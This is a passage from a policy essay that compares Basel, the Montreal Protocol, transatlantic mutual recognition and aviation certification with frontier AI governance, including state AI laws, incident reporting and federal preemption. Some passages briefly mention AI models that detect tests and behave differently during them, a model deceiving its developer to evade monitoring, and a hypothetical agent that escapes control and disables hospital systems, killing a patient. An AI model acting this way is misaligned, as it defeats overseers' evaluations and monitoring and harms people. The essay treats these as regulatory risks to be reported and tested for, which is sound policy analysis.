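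Banks also learned to work around the risk weights. A loan to a heavily indebted start-up carried the same weight as one to a company with a top credit rating, Oatley notes, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan and charge more interest. They could repackage assets to reduce the capital they had to hold without reducing their risk. The US central bank estimated that securities used for this purpose amounted to more than 25% of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. Fixing the weights took until 2004, partly because each proposed change helped some countries' banks and hurt others'. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee had to write a third version, Basel III. In the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the former British regulator Howard Davies judged it impossible to say whether American policy would end up incompatible with Basel III.

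### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemicals damage the ozone layer, which protects people everywhere from ultraviolet light, so a country that gave them up alone would bear the whole cost and get only a fraction of the benefit. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries still restricted them early because their citizens worried about the health risks. Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed international limits at first.

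The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set timetables for cutting the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, and provided for bans on importing products containing them from those countries. According to Brack, an outside country could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the main purpose had been to attract members or to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The restrictions could do both, and *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a 2023 technical note for the plastics treaty talks, treats attracting members and preventing free riding as parts of the same problem.

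The effect of such a restriction depends on how many countries have already joined. Suppose a country saves 40 by staying outside the treaty and loses 10 in trade for each member that stops trading with it. It does better by joining once the treaty has more than four members. The protocol started well above such a tipping point because the 46 mostly developed countries that joined in the late 1980s included key producers and consumers of the chemicals, as the Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action* points out. *World Ozone Day* (Banerjee, 2025) reports that the protocol now has 198 parties and covers about 100 substances.

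Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe a threat to use them. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that, partly for this reason, restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility. CFCs were a tiny part of world trade, so countries could carry out the threat with little harm to themselves.

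Poorer countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and could not easily afford new equipment. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay for their transition. Industry's position changed once chemists had found substitutes for CFCs. The American company DuPont came to support a phase-out, partly because it was well placed to sell the replacements.

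*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on managing attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, attributes much of the protocol's success to its choice of what to measure. Governments report how much of each chemical their industries produce and use, which is much easier to establish than how far one country has thinned the ozone layer. Officials can check the reports against trade statistics, and scientists measure the chemicals in the atmosphere independently. In 2019 these measurements helped researchers trace an unexpected rise in one banned CFC largely to eastern China.

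*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no member has withdrawn from the protocol, although members may do so after four years. A country that left would face the trade restrictions it had helped to impose.

### Trading test results across the Atlantic

The 1998 EU–US mutual recognition agreement covered tests and inspections in six sectors, but not the rules themselves.

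| Sector | Result | What regulators had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Worked | Foreign laboratories' readings against published technical limits |
| Electromagnetic interference | Worked | The same |
| Recreational boats | Worked | Little that was new, as the US already let builders certify their own boats |
| Electrical safety | Stalled, and the EU suspended it | Foreign laboratories that the US workplace safety agency had not approved itself |
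| Medical devices | Never fully came into use | Assessments by private European bodies |
| Drug factories | Began in 2017 | Inspections by the other side's officials |

Recognition worked where regulators already relied on outside laboratories or manufacturers and where a test produced a number. Laboratories in Munich and Maryland, for example, will get about the same reading when they measure a radio transmitter's interference. In the sectors that stalled, an agency had to give up a judgement it considered its own, and it would have taken the blame if someone died. Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, but safety agencies had to carry it out and had little to gain from cheaper exports.

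Inspecting a drug factory requires much more judgement than measuring interference. An inspector decides whether records look honest and whether a dirty filter is an isolated lapse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore had to assess each European country's inspectorate separately. The agreement allowed three years for this, but that period ended without a working arrangement, and the EU then grew from 15 members to 28.

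The FDA's incentives changed when drug production moved to Asia. In 2008 American authorities linked dozens of deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with ingredients from China. Inspectors the FDA sent to well-run German factories were unavailable to visit factories it knew little about. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff watched European inspectorates audit each other. The FDA recognised the inspectorates of the first eight countries in November 2017 and the last in July 2019. Either side can still inspect a factory itself if it has a reason to.

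A separate agreement on ships' equipment, such as life rafts, took effect in 2004 with far less trouble. Both sides already based their rules on the same international standards, so each could accept equipment that the other had approved under its own rules.

### Aviation certification and the 737 MAX

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept another's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy if the standards behind it meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created. The United States and the EU went further for new designs. The authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the certification work, and the other reviews selected features before it validates the result. An agreement in force since 2011 formalised this arrangement. A manufacturer avoids proving the same thing twice, and neither authority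 has to employ enough engineers to examine every foreign aircraft from scratch.

This trust suffered badly after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. European regulators had relied largely on the FAA's work when they validated the aircraft, so recognition spread the FAA's mistake to many other countries.

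China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash. The EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. European regulators then ran their own review and test flights, and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. They also said they would examine future American designs more closely. The transatlantic agreement survived, helped by decades of cooperation and by each side's right to re-examine a design when it has doubts.

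Karpf's worry that AI developers' money would compromise outside evaluators applies even more strongly to evaluators the developer employs. Under mutual recognition, foreign governments that did not choose those evaluators would be exposed to the same risk.

### Which of these conditions does AI share?

Officials can count the computation used to train an AI model. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues that an imperfect price on emissions still worked better than none, and that regulators could build on a measure of computation weighted by risk. However, computation is a less reliable guide to harm than tonnes of CFCs. A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage wherever it is released, whereas two models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can differ enormously in how much they help an attacker. A compute threshold is therefore more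 like Basel's risk weights, which regulators could agree on because they were simple, but which banks could exploit because they were crude.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on the Basel experience to argue against fixed thresholds, because companies can stay just below them. Basel III lets regulators demand extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and the paper proposes similarly tightening requirements on leading AI labs when capabilities surge. A coordinating body would make the final decision, guided by a published index. Its discretion would make the rule harder to game, but rival governments would have to trust the body's judgment, which would be difficult when they have not yet agreed even on a fixed threshold.

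Better measurements of AI models would help more. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) cites product safety certification as a precedent and proposes that each AI system carry a machine-readable label with comparable figures for bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Laboratories in different countries could probably learn to produce matching figures for energy use, as they do for radio interference. But none of these figures measures how easily someone could use a model to build a weapon. For the gravest risks, testers still have to rely on judgement, as drug inspectors do. Mutual recognition of AI tests would need to solve this problem first, so it is likely to be slow.

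When the Basel Committee began, banks from about a dozen countries did roughly 90% of international banking. Frontier AI development is concentrated in even fewer countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the number of actors as an obstacle for AI, which it says involves more diverse actors than climate policy does. That is true of AI in general, but an agreement on frontier models could start with a handful of companies. The harder problem is that the two most important countries are strategic rivals, whereas the Basel agreement began between allies. Rivals can still strike a bargain. The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, after winning an allowance for factories it was already building, although CFCs had little military value.

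Compliance with AI rules is much harder to observe, because air sampling can't reveal whether a company has trained a forbidden model, and developers use their strongest systems internally before outsiders see them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international body could monitor governments instead, as ICAO does when it checks whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. This is cheaper and less intrusive than inspecting data centres. But a similar audit would probably have rated the FAA among the world's best regulators in 2017, the year it approved the flawed Boeing 737 MAX. Such an audit could show that a country has a competent regulator, but not that the regulator had understood a particular model. An agreement between rival powers would probably need inspections closer to those used in arms control.

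AI also lacks a dominant market whose government wants strict rules. In 1987 the United States had both the leading financial centre and a legislature demanding safer banks. Today it has the leading AI developers, but its federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments, while the EU has binding rules and few frontier developers. Chinese developers would also be harder to pressure than Japanese banks were, because their home market is enormous. Clubs that restrict trade in chips or AI services would need another source of leverage.

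Simmons's explanation for the spread of Basel suggests another difference between banking and AI. A bank that lends to a weak bank may lose its own money, so it has a reason to care about the other's capital. A company that buys an AI model loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Customers will reward a developer for reliability and for protecting their data, so standards for reliability and data protection could spread without much enforcement, but standards against misuse probably won't.

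*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus on the risk, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that settled who would pay. Governments could copy the economic arrangements by giving poorer countries money or access to technology. But they can't create a scientific consensus on AI risk by agreement, and frontier models have no obvious substitute. The nearest equivalent would be a method that makes models safer without making them much less capable. A developer with such a method might lobby for rules that require it, as DuPont lobbied for limits on CFCs. DuPont's support helped to protect the ozone layer, although the company stood to profit and critics would call such lobbying regulatory capture.

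Finally, an AI agreement would have to change quickly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats aviation and shipping as useful guides to common standards and accident investigation, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. Basel took 16 years to replace its first set of risk weights. The Montreal Protocol has adapted faster because its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification. For banking, Oatley proposed that countries agree on broad objectives, write their own detailed rules and submit those rules to international review. A similar arrangement for AI would let a regulator respond to a new danger within months. But each government could interpret the objectives in favour of its own companies, so the reviewers would need enough access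 and expertise to detect this.

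## How would mutual recognition of AI safety rules work?

Suppose a laboratory in London tests a new model and finds that novices who use it complete 40% of the steps for growing a dangerous virus, compared with 25% for novices who have only a search engine. The developer also wants to sell the model in the EU. European officials could order their own test, or they could rely on the British by accepting the laboratory's results, its finding that the developer has complied, or the British rule in place of their own.

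### Results, findings and whole rules

If the two sides recognise each other's *test results*, the EU's AI Office takes the two percentages, along with a record of how the laboratory got them, and decides whether the model meets EU rules. The EU gives up only the right to have the tests repeated. If they recognise each other's *findings*, the London assessor applies the EU's rules and the AI Office accepts its conclusion without judging the case again. If they recognise *whole rules*, compliance with British law counts as compliance with EU law, though Britain currently has no frontier AI law.

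The choice matters most if the British are more willing than the EU to accept a figure like 40%. Under a scheme that covers only test results, this difference has no effect, because the AI Office applies its own limit. Under a scheme that covers findings, an assessor working to EU rules should apply the EU's limit too, though a sympathetic one might interpret it generously. If the EU has accepted the whole British rule, the British limit applies there. The EU–US agreement of 1998 mostly covered findings, and it worked where a finding followed almost automatically from a measurement, which is true of few AI tests.

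### What the two sides have to settle

Jurisdictions first have to agree which models and dangers the scheme covers. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's, so California would have no assessment of it to offer. Partial overlap is enough for sharing test results, since two regulators can exchange evidence on cyberattacks while disagreeing about everything else. But partial overlap is a serious problem for recognising whole rules, because a developer that follows only the narrower rule leaves out the dangers that only the broader one covers.

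The jurisdictions must also decide who may do the assessing. A laboratory that only supplies results has to be competent, while one that issues findings must also know the foreign law and be independent, since its decision binds a regulator that didn't choose it. Illinois's frontier law has some usable criteria. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and the auditor needs experience working with specialists in frontier safety. California has also adopted what its governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If the scheme covers whole rules, each side has to assess the other's regulator instead, including its staff, its powers and its willingness to use them.

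Assessors need much more access to a model than a customer gets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days with a model before release and, where security allows, a version with few safeguards, according to a comparison of frontier laws by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The evidence this access produces is difficult to share across borders. Illinois lets developers stop an auditor from copying documents or taking them off the premises, and even the state's own officials receive a redacted report. California and Illinois allow their officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but neither law mentions foreign regulators. New York's law allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which might include the EU's AI Office. National security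 restrictions can also prevent foreign assessors from testing a model at all. In June 2026, CSIS reports, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Each side also needs to be able to stop relying on the other's work. A regulator that doubts a foreign test result can ask for another test. One that relies on foreign findings needs a right to reject a particular assessor's work, and one that relies on whole rules needs a right to withdraw recognition when the other side's law changes. California's law may soon change. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the governor had told state agencies to write AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher law. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework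 is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, set out next steps on mandatory standards. A partner whose rules matched California's 2025 law might not match the new one. Models change faster than laws do, so an agreement would also have to specify which version of a model a result covers and how large an update cancels it.

Some disputes will remain. Two institutes that disagree about a test result can run the test together. A dispute about a finding usually goes to a joint committee of regulators, and each country would want to keep the model off its market while the committee deliberates. A dispute about whether two laws still protect people equally well is harder to settle because it is partly political.

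### Four frontier regimes compared

The table compares the EU's code with the three American state laws as they stood in December 2026. The state columns are based on the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or S.B. 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or S.B. 315. The EU column combines the voluntary code with the AI Act, which sets the penalties. Developers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show another way that they comply with the Act.

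| | EU code and AI Act | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, though the AI Office can add or exempt models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Developers with full duties | Any that put such a model on the EU market | Revenue above $500 million | Same, for models built, deployed or operating in New York | Revenue above $500 million |
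| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed | Published, with redactions | Published in more detail, with redactions | Published, with redactions, from 2028 |
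| Outside checks | Independent evaluators for new models, with exceptions | None, but developers disclose any they use | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
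| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, apart from the duties above |

The AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for safety frameworks in almost the same words, so a developer can write one document to New York's more demanding standard and publish it for all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three laws use the same core template. For safety frameworks, that is closer to the truth than the emerging patchwork described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this may make it easier to comply in several states.

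The state laws differ more elsewhere. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's law, unlike New York's, protects whistleblowers. California, New York and Illinois don't accept reports filed under one another's laws, although New York and Illinois have the same deadline and nearly identical definitions of an incident. Mutual recognition between those two states would be about the easiest to arrange anywhere in frontier AI, and each could adopt it with a short amendment.

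A more basic problem with recognizing findings is that the existing laws produce very few of them. S.B. 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, so California depends on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The AI Office receives a safety report on each new model before it goes on sale in Europe, but does not certify the model. Illinois's audits will be the first formal findings that another jurisdiction could accept, but METR explains that the auditor checks whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. A foreign regulator that accepted such an audit would know that the developer had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

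### One incident and five offices

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer learns that it lost control of one of its AI agents overnight, and that the agent disabled a hospital group's computers in Europe and the United States and caused a patient's death. Engineers have already shut the agent down, so nobody is in imminent danger. All three state laws count a loss of control that kills someone as a critical safety incident. The EU's code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

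| Who receives the first report | Deadline | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2 days | 3 March |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | 72 hours | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's attorney general | 72 hours | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 16 March |

The state reports are short. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. The EU expects much more over time, including an analysis of the root cause and the corrective measures. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

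All three state laws already provide for limited recognition, but only of federal rules. Under S.B. 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law, so the state can still penalise it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying. Including guidance documents is unusual, because a developer that chose to follow voluntary federal guidance would become legally bound by it.

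New York's version is similar, except that developers must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. Illinois lets a federal rule substitute for its whole Act, but only if the rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. A federal rule would therefore have to be fairly demanding before all three states could accept it.

| Possible federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
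|---|---|---|---|
| Reports within 15 days | Could accept | Too slow | Too slow |
| Reports within 72 hours | Could accept | Could accept | Lacks audits |
| Reports within 72 hours and yearly independent audits | Could accept | Could accept | Could accept |

No federal law of this kind exists, so nobody has used these provisions. If Congress passed the rule in the middle row, the developer in the example would report to a federal agency instead of California, send a copy to New York, and still file with both Illinois offices and the EU. There would still be five recipients. The rule in the bottom row would reduce that to three.

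If the states accepted the EU's reporting rules as well, one report to Brussels by 3 March would meet every deadline in this example. But if the agent had killed someone without disrupting a hospital, the EU's ten days would be too slow for New York and Illinois. The state laws also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if no one has been hurt yet. The code's deadlines are for actual harm and serious security breaches. The states could therefore lose some of their most useful early warnings if they accepted the EU's rules in full.

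A common form would be safer. The developer would fill in one report covering every jurisdiction's questions and send it to all five offices by the earliest deadline. No regulator would lose any information, and California would hear about the incident 13 days sooner. This would save developers little work, though, because serious incidents are rare and the first reports are short.

Recognition could save far more on tests before release. If three jurisdictions each required a four-week evaluation, one after another, the delay would use up about $230 million of the training cost of the $1 billion model in the earlier estimate. Accepting a single evaluation would save two thirds of that. At present only the EU's code calls for independent evaluators before release, so there is almost no duplication to remove. The case for recognition will be much stronger if Britain, California or others make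 testing compulsory.

### Early steps towards recognition

Article 39 of the AI Act already allows the EU to use assessors from other countries. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Under Article 39, an organisation outside the EU can do the same work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the organisation meets the EU's requirements or an equivalent standard. This is recognition of findings, because the foreign assessor applies EU rules. The EU could add AI to the recognition agreements it has with countries such as Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

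Article 39 of the EU AI Act does little for frontier AI, because the Act doesn't require notified bodies to approve general-purpose models. Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, need only the developer's own assessment. The article matters mainly for AI in products such as medical devices, where the Act's high-risk rules don't apply until August 2028.

Government institutes have done more to share frontier tests. The British and American AI institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. A wider network of institutes began joint exercises at about the same time. In 2025 it tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on data leaks and fraud and Britain leading the work on cyberattacks. These exercises were useful because they showed the institutes how much small differences in method can change a score,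 which they would need to know before accepting each other's results. The exercises weren't regulation, and no developer avoided a legal duty through them.

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. Its results would be an obvious choice for other countries to recognise. But some of the most important tests, such as those for help with nuclear weapons, rely on secret information, so foreign regulators aren't allowed to see the methods and can't judge them.

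Standards bodies have produced crosswalks, documents that match each requirement in one standard with the nearest one in another. NIST, the US standards agency, published one with Singapore in 2023 for their voluntary AI frameworks. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that developers' own safety frameworks line up well with the EU's code. Crosswalks help developers reuse their paperwork, but they match subjects better than strictness. California requires a developer to describe how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to do what it describes. The EU's code sets a minimum level of protection, which must guard against insiders and non-state outside attackers. A crosswalk would match these two duties, although a developer could satisfy California's with a much weaker plan than the code requires.

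OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal on 11 August 2025, while California was still debating S.B. 53. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked the governor in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication and that national bodies, which have access to sensitive information, can carry out tests that a state can't. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, which he said were unlikely to obey them. Seven weeks later the governor signed S.B. 53, which defers to federal rules on incident reporting but does not defer to EU rules.

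OpenAI has since asked California for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, the company proposed that S.B. 53 require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. An executive at a company that sells AI control systems told him that the requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but might also be necessary. If California agreed, its law would be stricter on this point than the one OpenAI had earlier asked it to waive for signatories.

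### Would developers choose the weakest regime?

When a developer can enter a market by complying with any of several regimes, it has a reason to pick the least demanding. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, calls OpenAI's 2025 letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" for this reason. The accusation is unfair to the EU half of Lehane's proposal, because a developer that followed the EU's code would meet a stricter standard than S.B. 53 in most respects. But California would have accepted a signature without checking that the developer followed the code. The accusation is fair to the federal half, which was weaker still, since CAISI's agreements are voluntary and don't require anyone to publish a safety framework. Even Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, could have escaped California's requirements by making an agreement with CAISI.

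Governments can prevent this by agreeing on a common floor, a set of minimum duties that a regime must include to be recognised. The three states already set a floor by insisting that federal rules be equivalent or stricter, and Illinois's is higher because it includes audits. Enforcement also needs a floor. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million and California's is $1 million per violation. If the EU accepted compliance with California's law and left the penalties to California, developers would face much smaller penalties for breaking the rules. California's own method solves this by treating a breach of the recognised rule as a breach of local law, with the local penalty.

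A common minimum standard may be low. Basel's negotiators chose a minimum that most banks already met, and CSIS describes the measures that frontier laws share as a minimum common denominator. A low standard does little harm if it only determines which test results a regulator will look at, but it does much more harm if developers can follow it instead of a stricter law.

### Is AI testing mature enough?

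Certifying an AI model is far harder than certifying a radio transmitter. Scores depend on how testers phrase a task and how many attempts they allow, and some models can detect tests and behave differently during them. A certificate could therefore give false confidence in several countries at once, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Competent testers may also be scarce, and CSIS notes that the code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it can't find a suitable one.

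This is a good argument against recognising findings that a model is safe, but it is weaker against sharing test results. A regulator that receives the full record of an experiment, including the prompts, settings and failed attempts, can decide how much to trust it and rerun part of the test. Because the methods are immature, regulators have reason to want more evidence from abroad, as long as nobody treats it as conclusive.

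Sharing results can still increase risk if it leads to fewer tests. Suppose two laboratories each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time, so dropping the second test would raise the chance of missing it from 9% to 30%. If both laboratories use the same method and have the same blind spots, the second test adds very little. Governments could therefore gain more by dividing up the work than by cancelling it. One institute could test whether a model can help with biological weapons while another tests whether it can help with cyberattacks, with a few repeated experiments to check that each institute is reliable.

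### Can rules with different aims be equivalent?

CSIS concludes that frontier AI laws take similar approaches to governing a model but differ in which risks they cover. The EU's code covers large-scale manipulation, while US state laws cover only catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that is very good at misleading voters could comply with every state law and still break the EU's rules, so European regulators would find it hard to recognize those laws as equivalent to their own.

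The laws also differ in whom they are meant to inform. California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with "structured transparency" to build up evidence for later regulation. The EU's code emphasizes supervision more, so the AI Office sees the framework and the public may get only a summary. If California accepted compliance with the code as a full substitute for compliance with its own law, its residents could lose documents that journalists and independent researchers now use to hold developers to their promises, even though the code is stricter.

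Governments can avoid much of this by recognising each other's evidence one danger at a time. All four regimes cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so every regulator could use test results on those three. The EU could still test for manipulation by itself, and California could still require publication. A developer would save less than if one law replaced another, but neither public would lose any protection.

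The US federal government would probably have to sign any binding version of even this modest bargain with the EU, because the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between a state and a foreign power. The federal government has a testing institute but no frontier AI law for the EU to recognise. States often sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, however, and California could also accept European test results without asking for anything in return. Other jurisdictions might follow, since *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in implementing S.B. 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

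## Can one US national rule replace state rules without lowering safety?

Several members of Congress have proposed a trade in which AI companies would get one national rule in place of many state rules, and safety advocates would get a binding federal standard. The United States doesn't yet have such a standard, and only Congress can enact both parts of the trade. Whether the trade would lower safety depends on how demanding the federal duties are and how many state laws Congress overrides.

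### What survives under each design

Congress could set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling that they may not exceed. A moratorium would stop states from enforcing AI laws for some years, with or without a federal rule to replace them. Congress could also limit preemption to frontier safety, so that federal law would displace state rules on matters such as audits and incident reports for the most capable models but leave other state AI laws in place.

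Each has a different effect on New York's requirement to report a serious incident within 72 hours. Suppose a federal law allows 15 days, and a developer discovers an incident on the morning of 1 March 2027.

| Design | New York's 72-hour duty | First report due | A state law protecting children from harmful chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Survives alongside the federal duty | 4 March | Survives |
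| Ceiling on all AI rules | Gives way to the federal duty | 16 March | Falls if it is stricter than federal law |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | Unenforceable | No US deadline | Unenforceable |
| Preemption limited to frontier safety | Gives way to the federal duty | 16 March | Survives |

Under either a ceiling or narrow preemption, officials would receive incident reports 12 days later than under New York's deadline. Congress could avoid that delay by copying New York's deadline. A floor would not lower safety, but it would give companies almost no benefit, because they would have to meet the federal duty on top of the state ones. Serious negotiations have therefore been about how broad the preemption should be.

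### Preemption with little in return

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters later offered to shorten it to five years. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

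The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated the five-year version but abandoned it, saying that states should be free to protect children and artists until Congress did so itself. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters of the moratorium joined the majority once they knew they had lost. But it showed that many Republicans would not give up their own states' laws without getting something in return.

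Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. They still had no agreed federal standard to offer, and Democrats, state attorneys general and some Republican governors objected. The leaders left preemption out of the final bill.

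President Trump then used his existing powers to issue an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order couldn't repeal state laws, so it told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to consider withholding federal money from states that kept them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow AI legislation. Colorado is weak evidence for this, since it had postponed its main AI law before the order. Illinois is a cleaner test of the order's effect on frontier rules. About seven months after the order, its governor signed a frontier law stricter than California's, despite the threat to the state's funding.

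The White House also drafted a law for Congress. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a plan that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator. For safety advocates, this was slightly better than the moratorium, but it still lacked the binding frontier standard they wanted.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first offer with substantial concessions on both sides. On 4 June 2026, they published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Roll Call, 2026). Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had supported stricter oversight. She said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the draft.

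Much of the federal half copied California's duties on safety frameworks and incident reports, including the 15-day deadline. Large frontier developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government, within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether a developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The government's testing centre, CAISI, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules for auditors. A company could face fines of $1 million a day for each violation.

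In exchange, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still enforce laws that apply to every kind of business and laws on what happens after a model's release.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. A commission of House Democrats said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too broad.

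The difficulty is that "development" included training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe to release. For example, an Idaho law on how chatbots treat children is written to regulate the companies that operate chatbots, but an operator might have to retrain the model to obey it. Bullock expects courts to look at what such a law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, the draft could have displaced some child safety laws without offering any federal protection for children. The Future of Privacy Forum also found it hard to say where development ends and deployment begins.

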